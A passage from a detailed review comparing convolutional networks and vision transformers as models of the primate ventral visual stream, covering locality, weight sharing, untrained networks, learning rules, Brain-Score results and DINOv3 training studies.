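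Here d is the length of a query, and dividing by its square root stops the products from becoming too large as queries get longer. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights for each patch add up to 1. For instance, if an image had only three patches and their scaled products with one query were 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, the whole operation is

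Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where softmax stands for the exponentials and the division. A block does this several times in parallel with different learned matrices, and each of these parallel operations is called a head.

With the usual 196 patches, one attention head computes 196 × 196, or 38,416, weights for each image. Receptive fields grow much more abruptly than in a CNN. Cutting the image into patches is a convolution with a filter width and stride of 16, so each token starts with a receptive field 16 pixels wide. If the whole image spans 10°, that is about 0.7°, a plausible size for V1. The first self-attention layer then extends the field to all 224 pixels. The map stays 14 by 14 through the last layer, whereas VGG-16 shrinks its map to 7 by 7.

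For a single channel, a convolution computes

z_i = Σ_j w_(i−j) x_j

so the weight depends only on the distance and direction between positions i and j, and it is zero beyond the filter's width. In self-attention, the weight a_ij can be large for any pair of positions. Self-attention can still behave like convolution. If nine heads each learned to attend to a fixed neighbour, including the patch itself, together they could reproduce a three-by-three filter over patches. VanRullen and Alamia cite a proof that convolutions are a subset of the operations self-attention can perform. A ViT is therefore free to compute locally, and the anatomical argument depends on whether it does so after training.

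### Weight sharing

CNNs are also built to use exactly the same filter weights at every position, which the cortex probably does not do. To share weights, many neurons would have to keep their connection strengths precisely matched. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, point out that weight sharing in the brain has no empirical support, although they consider the local wiring of CNNs very realistic. Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, argue that real neurons cannot share weights, because a connection can change only in response to signals available at that connection.

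Pogodin and colleagues tested how much weight sharing matters by using locally connected networks, which are wired like CNNs but let every unit learn its own weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, a locally connected ResNet classified 80.9% of images correctly, compared with 88.3% for the convolutional version. Units in different places can learn similar filters if the network sees each image in many positions, much as eye movements shift an image on the retina. But training with 16 shifted copies of each image raised accuracy only to 85.0%, and an animal is unlikely to see that many shifted views of every image.

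Their other remedy is a phase resembling sleep, which periodically interrupts training. Lateral connections, which link neurons within the same layer, make the input layer produce a repeating pattern, so that all the neurons in a group receive the same input x. An inhibitory neuron supplies the group's average response, z̄. Each neuron i then adjusts its weights w_i according to

Δw_i ∝ −(z_i − z̄)x − γ(w_i − w_i^init)

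where z_i is its own response, w_i^init is its weights at the start of the sleep phase and γ is a small constant. If a neuron responds more strongly than average, the first term reduces the weights responsible. The second term keeps the weights from drifting too far. After enough different patterns, every neuron in the group has weights close to the group's original average. The rule needs only signals that the neuron could receive. In a simulated circuit of 100 neurons, the weights became almost identical within minutes of simulated time.

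For ImageNet, the researchers skipped this simulation and set the weights directly to each group's average. They used an 18-layer ResNet with half the usual number of channels, trained each version once and submitted it to Brain-Score.

| Version | ImageNet accuracy | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Mean of the four areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 63.5% | 0.493 | 0.313 | 0.459 | 0.370 | 0.409 |
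| Local, no sharing | 46.7% | 0.542 | 0.291 | 0.448 | 0.354 | 0.409 |
| Local, sharing after every batch | 61.7% | 0.512 | 0.339 | 0.468 | 0.406 | 0.431 |
| Local, every 10 batches | 59.3% | 0.508 | 0.322 | 0.478 | 0.399 | 0.427 |
| Local, every 100 batches | 54.5% | 0.523 | 0.293 | 0.467 | 0.370 | 0.413 |

Pogodin and colleagues acknowledge that sharing after every batch of 256 images is too frequent to be a realistic form of sleep, but sharing every ten batches recovered most of the lost accuracy. They conclude that the brain could approximate convolution, so CNNs remain good models of the ventral stream. They also report that the versions with frequent sharing fit the neural data better than the CNN did.

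Weight sharing also seems to have little effect on how well the networks in the table predict neural responses. Removing it entirely lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points but left the average neural score unchanged, with a gain in V1 and small losses elsewhere. Each version was trained only once, so the other differences in the last column may be due to chance. The objection about weight sharing therefore does little to weaken the case for CNNs as predictors of neural responses, but their success does not show that the cortex shares weights.

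The objection applies equally to ViTs because they share weights just as extensively. A ViT applies the same linear map to every patch, the same three matrices to every token to make queries, keys and values, and then the same small network to every token. Pogodin and colleagues make this point about patches and note that their sleep phase would also work for them if lateral connections linked neurons at the same relative position in different patches.

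### How local trained vision transformers are

A ViT has access to the whole image from the first block, but its heads can learn to attend mostly to nearby patches. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far each head reaches by averaging the distance between each patch and the patches it drew on, weighted by attention, over 5,000 images. In ViTs trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, the lowest layers had a mixture of local and global heads, while the highest layers had only global heads.

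The local heads appeared only with enough training data. When the researchers trained the two largest ViTs on ImageNet alone, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and accuracy was much worse. Raghu and colleagues infer that local processing in early layers is important for recognising objects. Large ViTs have to learn this local processing, which is built into CNNs.

Raghu and colleagues also compared groups of attention heads from the ViT's first block with the lower layers of a ResNet, using a measure that, like RSA, compares patterns of similarity between images. The most local heads computed features most like the ResNet's, and the resemblance fell steadily as the heads became more global. Across the whole networks, the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's. The ViT apparently needed fewer layers to compute similar features, partly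 because it could combine information from distant parts of the image in earlier layers.

Attention distance does not fully determine how much a token depends on distant patches, because each block adds the output of self-attention to the token it started with. A patch's own content therefore carries forward even if attention ranges widely. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) measured which pixels affected the final tokens and found that each token depended mainly on its own patch, with a small contribution from the others. Effective receptive fields did not differ between model sizes before training, but after training a larger ViT had a wider one.

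Huang, Kotar and colleagues (2024), in *Are ViTs as global as we think?*, compared ViTs with CNNs after adjusting for differences in number of layers and map resolution. They found that ViTs had a strong bias towards local processing, similar to that of CNNs, particularly after training. They suggest that this could explain why the two kinds of network predict neural responses about equally well, but their conference abstract does not report a test of whether more local ViTs predict those responses better. It also gives no effect sizes.

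Raghu and colleagues had reported larger effective receptive fields in the lower layers of ViTs than in those of ResNets, with a shift to global fields about halfway through the ViTs. The two studies are compatible if the difference between architectures is real but much smaller than their wiring would allow. In both, the effective receptive field of a ViT token can be strongest at the token's own patch. The dependence on that patch was far weaker when Raghu and colleagues measured the output of self-attention before adding the original token, so how local a ViT appears depends on where in the block it is measured.

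If networks that can combine distant patches learn to compute locally, then local processing may be a good way to recognise objects in photographs, and evolution could have arrived at it in the cortex for the same reason. Local wiring in the cortex is therefore weaker evidence for CNNs as models of the ventral stream, because a trained ViT can acquire some of the same local behaviour. It is still some evidence for CNNs as models of development, since an animal born with local wiring doesn't need millions of images to learn to process images locally.

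A ViT can also retain more information about position than a ResNet. In the final block of the ViTs that Raghu and colleagues studied, each token still most resembled its own part of the image, while units at a given position in the last layer of the ResNets resembled a broad range of locations. IT neurons have limited receptive fields and are at least somewhat sensitive to position (DiCarlo and Maunsell, 2003), so losing position information does not in itself make a network a better model of IT.

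In *V1T*, Li, Cornacchia and colleagues (2023) trained a ViT-based model directly on recordings from mouse V1. It predicted responses more than 12.7% better than earlier convolutional models, and its attention weights correlated with the receptive fields of the recorded populations. The model also used information about the animals' behaviour, and mouse V1 differs from primate V1. Still, the result bears on whether a model of V1 needs convolution throughout, because it shows that a transformer can learn where a population's receptive fields lie without starting from a filter of fixed width.

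### Lateral connections, feedback and attention

The premise that neurons sample small regions applies to feedforward connections. Lateral connections and feedback can make a V1 neuron's response depend on parts of the image far outside its receptive field.

Some researchers compare these lateral connections to self-attention, but a recurrent network is a closer comparison, because distant information also arrives there over successive steps. Pogodin and colleagues note that neurons with similar preferences tend to have strong lateral connections, and self-attention also links patches according to their content. But self-attention calculates new weights for each image in a single forward pass, while the strength of a lateral connection changes slowly through learning, and its signals arrive after the neuron's first response.

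VanRullen and Alamia describe attention in the psychological sense as the work of a separate network in the frontal and parietal lobes. That network receives signals from the visual areas, determines which places or features matter, and sends back signals that strengthen or weaken their activity. On their account, most of this happens after the first forward sweep, whereas self-attention in a ViT is part of the forward sweep.

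VanRullen and Alamia built a model of this arrangement by adding an attention system to existing CNNs. Each position in the connected layers produces a key and a query. The system averages all the queries into one and compares it with every key. On the next pass, it increases activity where the match is good and reduces it where the match is poor. The CNN's own weights do not change. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.43% to 68.84% for an 18-layer ResNet and from 74.94% to 75.23% for ResNet-50. A small CNN improved more, from 52.54% to 56.03% on images in 100 categories. Such a system can therefore help recognition, but they did not compare it with neural recordings.

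A standard ViT has no counterpart to the cortex's lateral connections or feedback, but *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) combines self-attention with recurrence.

### Architectures between the two

Many newer networks combine features of CNNs and ViTs. Swin, a transformer from 2021, starts with patches of 4 by 4 pixels and restricts self-attention to windows of 7 by 7 patches. It shifts the windows between blocks so that information can cross their borders, and it merges neighbouring patches at several points, which shrinks the map. The transformers LeViT and DaViT, which Gokce and Schrimpf cite, also depart from the standard design. LeViT begins with convolutions and shrinks its map with depth, and DaViT alternates attention among positions with attention among channels.

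ConvNeXt also combines features of the two designs, but it is a convolutional network modified to resemble a transformer. Like a transformer block, each of its blocks first combines information across positions and then processes each position separately with a small network. Its first layer cuts the image into patches 4 pixels wide, and its first block applies a seven-by-seven filter to them. By the receptive-field formula, a unit in that block spans 4 + 6 × 4 = 28 pixels. A window in Swin's first block also spans 7 × 4 = 28 pixels, or about 1.3° if the image spans 10°, which is within the typical range of receptive-field sizes in V1.

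| Property | Cortex | ResNet | Standard ViT | Swin | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early units draw on a small region | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The spatial map becomes coarser | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| All positions share the same learned weights | No known mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights between positions depend on the image | Not known in the forward sweep | No | Yes | Yes | No |

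The anatomical argument therefore favours local, hierarchical networks over standard ViTs, but it doesn't favour convolution over attention, because Swin uses attention and is also local and hierarchical. A network's wiring also doesn't fully determine what it does after training. In the 2023 study of effective receptive fields, Swin's were wider than the standard ViT's, even though Swin confines attention to windows.

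A ResNet and a standard ViT differ in the locality of their connections, the shrinking of the map and the source of their weights. If the two predict IT equally well, it could be that none of these properties matters or that their effects cancel out. Comparing ConvNeXt with Swin comes closer to isolating the effect of image-dependent weights. Isolating the effect of locality requires removing local connections while changing as little else as possible, the opposite of what Pogodin and colleagues did. Researchers have tried removing local connections in this way in untrained networks.

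## Convolutional networks that predict cortex without training

An untrained network has random weights, so any success it has in predicting neural responses comes from its architecture and from the regression that links its units to neurons. Yamins and colleagues generated small CNNs with random filters in 2014, and some fitted IT much better than others, but there were no non-convolutional networks among them for comparison. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025), in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*, compared untrained CNNs with untrained networks of other kinds. Their results are the most direct evidence so far that convolution itself helps a network predict the ventral stream.

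### Random networks of three kinds

Kazemian and colleagues built dozens of untrained CNNs, ViTs and fully connected networks. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes how they kept adding random features to the last layer of each network, enlarging it by orders of magnitude. They then fitted a linear map from these features to recordings from macaque V4 and IT, and to human fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet as the benchmark.

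CNNs, transformers and fully connected networks all predicted responses better as they grew wider, but the CNNs improved far more. The best CNNs combined pooling, a nonlinearity and more channels in each successive layer. Some of these rivalled the trained AlexNet in macaque IT. In humans, they came close to AlexNet in early visual cortex but reached only about 70% of its performance in higher ventral areas. Transformers and fully connected networks with the same number of features consistently performed much worse than the CNNs.

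The 70% figure may overstate the untrained networks' performance. If it is a ratio of correlations, the usual score in this field, these networks explained only about half as much variance as AlexNet (0.7² = 0.49). ScienceBlog suggests that meaning and feedback matter more in the higher human areas than in the areas recorded in monkeys. The two datasets also differ in their images and type of measurement, so the gap between them need not reflect a difference between species.

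### Nonlinearity, locality and the number of features

Kazemian and colleagues ran three controls to find out why width helped the CNNs. In one, they removed the rectification that follows each convolution. Performance dropped sharply, and widening the network no longer helped. Simple algebra shows why. Let φ(x) be the activity that image x produces in the layer below, and let W hold the random weights of the widened layer. Without rectification, the layer's output is Wφ(x), and a regression with weights v predicts

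v · Wφ(x) = (Wᵀv) · φ(x)

The right-hand side is a regression on φ(x), so extra rows in W add nothing new to the regression. With rectification, the two sides are no longer equal, and each random unit can supply a new feature. The same argument holds for any architecture, so this control explains how width works but is not evidence for preferring convolution.

In a control that bears on convolution, Kazemian and colleagues scrambled the images' pixels so that each filter covered scattered points instead of a single patch. The number of parameters stayed about the same, but predictions got worse and widening the network helped less. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same edge or surface, and a filter can respond to an edge only if it covers pixels on both sides. The control comes close to testing the anatomical argument for CNNs, because it removes local sampling and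 changes little else.

Scrambling the pixels does not remove weight sharing, since the network still applies the same filters to every group of points. This suggests that the loss of locality caused the drop. Consistent with this, Pogodin and colleagues had found that in trained networks, giving up weight sharing greatly reduced accuracy but left the average neural score unchanged.

The remaining control addressed the number of features, because a regression with more features to choose from can often find a better fit, whatever the features are. Kazemian and colleagues reduced the wide layer to its principal components, the directions along which its responses to images vary most. A reduced set of these components predicted brain responses almost as well as the full layer did. So the CNNs' advantage seems to come from the directions in which their responses vary, and the poor results of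 equally wide transformers support this.

### How much the regression learns

Although these networks are untrained, the complete model of a neuron is not. Its final stage is a regression fitted to the neuron's own responses, and a very wide random layer gives that regression a great deal to work with. With ridge regression, the predicted response to a new image x can be written as

ŷ(x) = Σ_i c_i k(x, x_i)

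where the x_i are the training images and k(x, x_i) is the sum of the products of the network's features for the two images. The coefficients c_i come from the neuron's recorded responses. In this form, the network contributes only a measure of how similar two images are, and everything specific to the neuron comes from the recordings. An untrained CNN evidently provides a better measure of similarity than an untrained transformer does. AlexNet had the benefit of a fitted map too, so the comparison between networks is fair, but it does not show that architecture alone produces responses like those of IT.

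The nine CNNs that Storrs and colleagues compared matched human IT best when they were both trained and fitted to brain data, so fitting does not make training unnecessary, at least in people. That study used RSA and networks of ordinary width, but its result agrees with Kazemian's in higher human visual areas, where training still seems to account for part of the match.

Matching AlexNet, which dates from 2012, is a harder test for models of macaque IT than the network's age suggests. In the comparison by Kubilius and colleagues, AlexNet scored almost as well on Brain-Score's IT benchmark as the best of the newer CNNs. But AlexNet did worse than the other nine networks at predicting responses to natural images in Wang's recordings from V3, V4 and IT. An untrained CNN that rivals AlexNet may therefore still fall short of newer networks on richer data.

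The untrained features are also poor for categorizing images, which the ventral stream is supposed to do. Kazemian and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of their best untrained CNN to categorize scene photographs from Places365. It did far worse than a classifier using the trained AlexNet. Features can therefore predict cortical responses well without making categories easy to read out, as Cadieu and colleagues had already found with V4 responses.

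An untrained ViT's poor score is weak evidence about how well it would model cortex after training. With the small random weights that engineers normally start from, a transformer's queries match all the keys about equally well, so each patch draws almost equally on every other patch. Some heads learn to attend locally only during training. ScienceBlog notes that heavily trained networks with very different architectures often end up with similar alignment. The finding is about inductive bias, in that convolution builds in part of what a transformer has to learn.

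In *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on the paper by Kazemian and colleagues, Wang and Ponce (2025) write that structure alone can help to explain the match between brains and models. Kazemian and colleagues suggest that development might refine and prune an overcomplete starting point, and they do not propose that the cortex is a bank of random features.

Two other projects narrow down what a convolutional model has to learn. *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex* describes a CNN whose filters are fixed wavelets, small wave patterns of set sizes and orientations. Training adjusts only how the network combines their outputs. This model rivalled a conventionally trained CNN in predicting human responses to natural scenes, so a good model may need to learn combinations of features but not the spatial filters themselves. *Cognitive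 Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes an evolutionary search for convolutional architectures that match the brain with all their weights left random. The resulting networks beat trained classifiers under both regression and RSA. But because the search selected architectures by their match to brain data, those data supplied information that would normally come from training on photographs.

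### Four learning rules compared at V1

Nearly all the networks in this field learn by backpropagation, which sends error signals backwards through the same connections that carried the image forwards. Biological neurons have no known way to do this precisely. If an untrained network matched the early visual areas as well as a trained one, the choice of learning rule would matter less for modelling those areas.

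In April 2026, an independent researcher reported a result of this kind. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained one small CNN with four rules. Besides backpropagation, these were:

- feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random connections;
- predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and learns from its mistakes;
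- spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is the opposite.

Leutenegger's study was small. The network had three convolutional layers and was trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, each 32 pixels wide. The brain data were fMRI responses from three people to 720 pictures from THINGS, each shown once. Leutenegger compared the network with the brain data using representational similarity analysis (RSA), without fitting a regression.

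| Learning rule | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | RSA score at V1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10.0% | 0.053 |
| Backpropagation | 75.0% | 0.022 |
| STDP | 57.4% | 0.027 |
| Predictive coding | 56.7% | 0.012 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8% | 0.009 |

The untrained network scored higher than every trained one in V1. In the lateral occipital complex (LOC), an object-selective region further along the human ventral stream, the network trained with backpropagation scored 0.011 higher than the untrained one. All these scores are tiny. One person's V1 data correlated with the average of the other two at only 0.051, so there was little reliable signal to predict. Each picture's average brightness alone scored 0.054, as high as the untrained network.

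*Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) later showed that the untrained network's lead at V1 depends on the analysis, including the size of the test pictures. The networks had learned from 32-pixel images but processed the test pictures at 224 pixels. When the test pictures were also 32 pixels wide, the two networks tied. As the pictures grew, the backpropagation network's score halved, from 0.046 to 0.023, while the untrained network's rose slightly.

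The November follow-up, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), traces the untrained networks' lead to a step in preparing the data. Voxels differ in their average response, and the results of correlation-based RSA depend on whether the researcher subtracts that average. Suppose the average pattern over three voxels is (3, 0, −3), and two images change it in opposite ways, to (4, −2, −2) and (2, 2, −4). The two responses correlate at −1 with the average subtracted, but at 0.5 with it left in. If the changes were a tenth as large, the second correlation would rise to 0.99, even though the changes would still be opposites. When the average is left in, the table of dissimilarities therefore reflects mainly how strongly each image drives the voxels, which in V1 depends largely on contrast.

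Subtracting the session's average pattern cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In the Natural Scenes Dataset, none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network under the standard normalisation. When Leutenegger left the average pattern in, the untrained network led, as predicted, by 0.116 and in all eight subjects. The THINGS data remain ambiguous under RSA, where nine of 28 analyses favoured the trained network, five favoured the untrained one, and the other 14 did not distinguish them.

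The result was clearer with ridge regression, where the trained network predicted V1 better than the untrained one in both datasets. This held whether the researcher averaged each feature over the whole image or kept its values on a grid of up to eight by eight positions. But a baseline using only brightness and local contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks. The comparison is therefore between two weak models of V1 and doesn't support strong claims about architecture or learning.

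The ranking of the learning rules is also uncertain. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), Leutenegger reported that predictive coding and STDP preserved more similarity to V1 during training than backpropagation did. That result came from a bug that left the normalisation layers of the predictive coding and STDP networks in the wrong mode. After the bug was fixed, predictive coding lost more similarity than backpropagation.

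These corrections don't undermine Kazemian's result, which used regression and much wider networks. Leutenegger's CNN had only 32 channels in the layer compared with V1, and width made random features useful in Kazemian's experiments. In a doctoral thesis, Farahat (2025) likewise reports that untrained CNNs predict responses well in early visual cortex if the model is complex enough, but not in late visual cortex. Together with the human data from Kazemian and Storrs, this suggests that architecture accounts for more of the match in early areas and training for more of it in late ones, though Kazemian's result for macaque IT is an exception.

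Better training can still improve models of the early areas. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, trained three stages based on AlexNet to correspond to V1, V2 and V4. Each stage had its own training objective, and no error signals passed between them. The stages learned from short artificial videos, made by gradually shifting and zooming ImageNet photographs. Each stage learned to respond steadily to one video and differently to different videos. The area and duration over which it did this doubled from stage to stage, in line with the growth of receptive fields.

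This network predicted the responses of macaque neurons in all three areas better than a matching network trained on labels, with or without adversarial training. The advantage remained when Yerxa and colleagues restricted the regression to fewer model units, so it did not depend on a large pool of features. All these networks were convolutional, but how they learned still affected how well they predicted the neurons, even in V1.

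### Learning shape from a newborn chick's views

If convolution provides useful structure before training, a CNN should need less experience than a transformer to learn the same thing. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, tested this with simulated views from the first days of a chick's life. In an earlier experiment, one of them had raised newborn chicks in white chambers where the only object was a rotating figure on a screen, whose two faces differed in shape and colour. The chicks still came to recognise new objects by shape.

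Pandey and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber and moved a camera through it, collecting 80,000 images for each rearing condition. They trained ViTs and a CNN on these images with a contrastive objective that treated views seen close together in time as matching. They then compared each network's responses to objects that varied in shape and colour. A network that had learned shape would respond more similarly to two objects of the same shape than to two of the same colour. Untrained ViTs grouped the objects by colour.

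When the camera moved freely and turned at each stop, every ViT except the smallest learned to group objects by shape. Pandey and colleagues then restricted the camera by holding its head still, making it jump between places, or confining it to a single row or column of the chamber. Under these restrictions, the ViTs usually learned shape only partially. One medium-sized ViT succeeded without views that changed in depth, but only four of ten further copies did, compared with nine of ten when the camera moved freely. The CNN learned shape in nearly every condition. Both kinds of network failed when the researchers shuffled the images, which removed the link between neighbouring moments.

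The CNN's built-in structure could plausibly explain the difference, but the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The CNN had 10 layers and 7.9 million parameters, while the ViTs had one to nine blocks and up to 59.4 million parameters. The CNN also trained on batches of 512 images, compared with 128 for the ViTs. Batch size matters for this kind of objective because it sets how many other views the network must distinguish from each view.

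Pandey and colleagues think brains are more like transformers, and the CNN's needing less experience doesn't by itself make it more like an animal. They cite evidence that newborn animals also rely on varied, continuous views, and an earlier comparison in which ViTs matched chicks' successes and failures in object recognition better than CNNs did. They speculate that a transformer-like learning process produces a CNN-like architecture before birth. If so, the newborn brain would already have some of the structure that gave the CNN its advantage. Deciding between the two networks would require knowing how chicks perform under the restricted conditions, but some of those, such as jumping instantly from place to place, are impossible for a real chick. The study compared the networks only with chicks' behaviour, so it bears on how visual systems might learn and only indirectly on the primate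 ventral stream.

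## Vision transformers tested on recordings from the ventral stream

Untrained transformers predict responses in the ventral stream much worse than untrained CNNs do, and many researchers expected trained transformers to be poor models of it too. Berrios and Deza (2022) explain why in *Joint Rotational Invariance and Adversarial Training of a Dual-Stream Transformer*. A transformer's computations have no straightforward counterpart in the ventral stream. Even its first step, turning image patches into tokens, doesn't obviously correspond to anything in the retina, thalamus or V1. Vision scientists therefore relied on CNNs such as AlexNet and ResNet, which at least filter locally, rectify and pool.

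### Seventy-two networks and human brain scans

A large comparison gave this expectation little support. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2021), in *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, fitted 72 networks to fMRI responses from 16 regions of the human visual system. The networks included transformers and MLP-mixers, which cut the image into patches as a ViT does but combine them with fixed weights, without attention or ordinary convolution. These large differences in design had very little effect on how well the networks predicted the fMRI responses. The training task had a clear effect, and networks trained to categorise images or trained without labels scored relatively high.

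Letting the regression reweight a network's features improved the predictions substantially, and the fitted weights worked just as well on thousands of new images, so overfitting did not explain the good scores. But a flexible regression may pick out the same few useful features from otherwise dissimilar networks. Most of the same researchers raised this concern in a larger study of 224 networks, *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (2024). Many of those networks predicted brain responses about equally well even though their internal representations clearly differed.

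The 2024 study also compared networks that differed in only one respect. According to Baghel and colleagues' summary, CNNs and ViTs with matched training were about equally similar to the human ventral stream, and the training task and images affected this similarity more than the architecture did. Both studies used fMRI, so they could have missed differences that recordings from monkeys would reveal.

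### A two-branch transformer in the Brain-Score competition

Brain-Score held its first competition from December 2021 to March 2022, with 33 benchmarks based on macaque recordings and human behaviour. Berrios and Deza entered CrossViT-18, a transformer with two branches that cut the same image into patches of different sizes. The branches exchange information through cross-attention, which updates a token in one branch using tokens from the other. Berrios and Deza chose this design partly because earlier work had linked processing at several scales to high Brain-Scores.

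Berrios and Deza started with a version of the network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for five more passes through the images, which they altered adversarially and rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. They added the rotations with the images of Brain-Score's behavioural benchmark in mind, so the network had some help with the test. They did little other tuning. Their best score came on their fourth submission, whereas the winner made nearly 60 submissions.

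CrossViT came second with an average of 0.488, behind the winner's 0.515. Its V4 score of 0.514 was the highest of any model on the platform at the time, and its IT score of 0.531 was the second highest.

The network can predict neurons in V1, V2, V4 and IT, but these scores do not mean that its stages correspond to the brain's. For each area, Berrios and Deza chose the layer that scored best on the public benchmarks and submitted it for scoring on the private ones. The same layer was best for V1, V2 and V4, so the network has no separate stages for these three areas. The best layer for IT was only four blocks further along the same branch.

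### Attention, the two branches and the training recipe

Berrios and Deza also submitted versions of CrossViT with one or neither of the two changes. They compared these versions with AlexNet and an adversarially trained VOneResNet-50, a ResNet that begins with a model of V1.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossViT | 83.1% | 0.473 | 0.274 | 0.478 | 0.484 | 0.500 | 0.442 |
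| CrossViT, rotations | 79.2% | 0.458 | 0.288 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.547 | 0.458 |
| CrossViT, adversarial | 64.6% | 0.497 | 0.343 | 0.508 | 0.519 | 0.441 | 0.462 |
| CrossViT, both | 73.5% | 0.493 | 0.342 | 0.514 | 0.531 | 0.562 | 0.488 |
| VOneResNet-50, adversarial | 71.7% | 0.531 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.522 | 0.545 | 0.492 |
| AlexNet | 63.3% | 0.508 | 0.353 | 0.443 | 0.447 | 0.370 | 0.424 |

Adversarial training produced most of the gain in the neural scores. Alone, it raised the V4 score by 0.030 and the IT score by 0.035, and adding rotations raised them by only another 0.006 and 0.012. The rotations mattered more for the behavioural score, which adversarial training alone lowered. Earlier studies had found that adversarial training also raises the Brain-Scores of ResNets, so the benefit is not specific to transformers.

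The recipe does not fully explain the V4 record, however. Before any extra training, CrossViT already scored 0.478 in V4, slightly more than VOneResNet-50. To find out whether any transformer would do as well, Berrios and Deza gave the same extra training to four plain ViTs of two sizes, with patches 16 or 32 pixels wide. Their V4 scores rose from between 0.398 and 0.454 to between 0.417 and 0.470, so none of them reached even the score that CrossViT had at the start. Their IT scores all rose too, but only to between 0.472 and 0.496. (Two of the four have identical published scores for V2, V4 and IT after the extra training, which may be a copying error.)

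Self-attention cannot explain CrossViT's lead in V4, because the plain ViTs also use self-attention. Berrios and Deza suspect that cross-attention helps the network encode local texture, which may be important in V4. The researchers downloaded these networks already trained, so CrossViT could also lead because its original training was better suited to the task.

CrossViT's two branches hardly affected the overall ranking. One plain ViT, helped by a behavioural score of 0.598, averaged 0.486 after the extra training, almost the same as CrossViT. The plain ViTs also did well in V1, scoring between 0.522 and 0.553 before the extra training. This was about the same as VOneResNet-50, even though VOneResNet-50 has a built-in model of V1.

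The experiment shows that a transformer could compete with the best CNNs of 2022 in V4 and IT, but it does not show that attention was an advantage, because it did not include a CNN with the same extra training, including rotations. Berrios and Deza emphasize the training, and tentatively suggest that it can lead very different architectures to similar representations. They also warn that a network may resemble the ventral stream on familiar kinds of image and differ from it on others.

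### Size, training and images in DINOv3

Earlier comparisons, including the one with 72 networks, mostly used networks that other people had trained, so architecture, task and images often varied together. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues trained their own networks and varied size, amount of training and type of image separately. All were versions of DINOv3, a ViT from Meta that learns without labels, so it can learn from images with no obvious categories.

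The versions ranged from 21 million to 7 billion parameters. Three others, with 300 million parameters each, differed only in whether their 10 million training images were everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. The researchers compared the networks with fMRI from eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) from four people who had viewed pictures from THINGS. MEG measures the weak magnetic fields that neural activity produces outside the head. It tracks changes from moment to moment but locates them only roughly.

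Raugel and colleagues used three scores. The encoding score is the usual correlation between predicted and measured responses, without a correction for noise. The spatial score measures whether deeper layers best predict regions farther from V1, and the temporal score measures whether they best predict later activity.

All three factors affected all three scores. Training had the largest effect on the encoding score, which rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. These figures are low because they average over many voxels, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Model size had a much smaller effect, with the encoding score rising only from 0.096 in the version with 21 million parameters to 0.107 in the version with 1.1 billion. This gain was larger in higher regions, including parts of the prefrontal cortex, than in V1 and V2.

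Training on any of the three types of image improved the scores, but ordinary photographs worked best in every region studied, even V1. Raugel and colleagues suggest this may be because ordinary photographs resemble what people see in daily life, or simply because they resemble the pictures shown in the scanner. Showing people satellite images or pictures of cells in the scanner would help separate these explanations.

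#### The order in which the match appears

The match to the brain developed in a regular order during training. The encoding score reached half its final value after about 2% of training, or 800 million images. Scores for V1 and V2 reached their halfway points early and those for prefrontal regions late. Across regions, the timing of the halfway point correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1. Scores for early MEG responses also reached their halfway points before scores for late responses.

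The order of the layers came from training. In the untrained network the order was, if anything, reversed, with the deepest layers best predicting regions near V1. The corresponding result for MEG, however, was not significant. The temporal score reached half its final value after 0.7% of training, and the spatial score after 4%. A ViT can therefore learn a sequence of stages that roughly follows the brain's, even without a CNN's built-in growth of receptive fields.

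How closely the model's stages follow the brain's depends on the measure. The paper's text gives a final temporal score of 0.96, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives 0.84. The spatial score was only about 0.4. It uses straight-line distance from V1 to approximate a region's place in the hierarchy, which the researchers acknowledge is crude. The published version, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3* (2026), also orders the regions along a known gradient from sensory to higher cortex, which gives a final score of 0.13.

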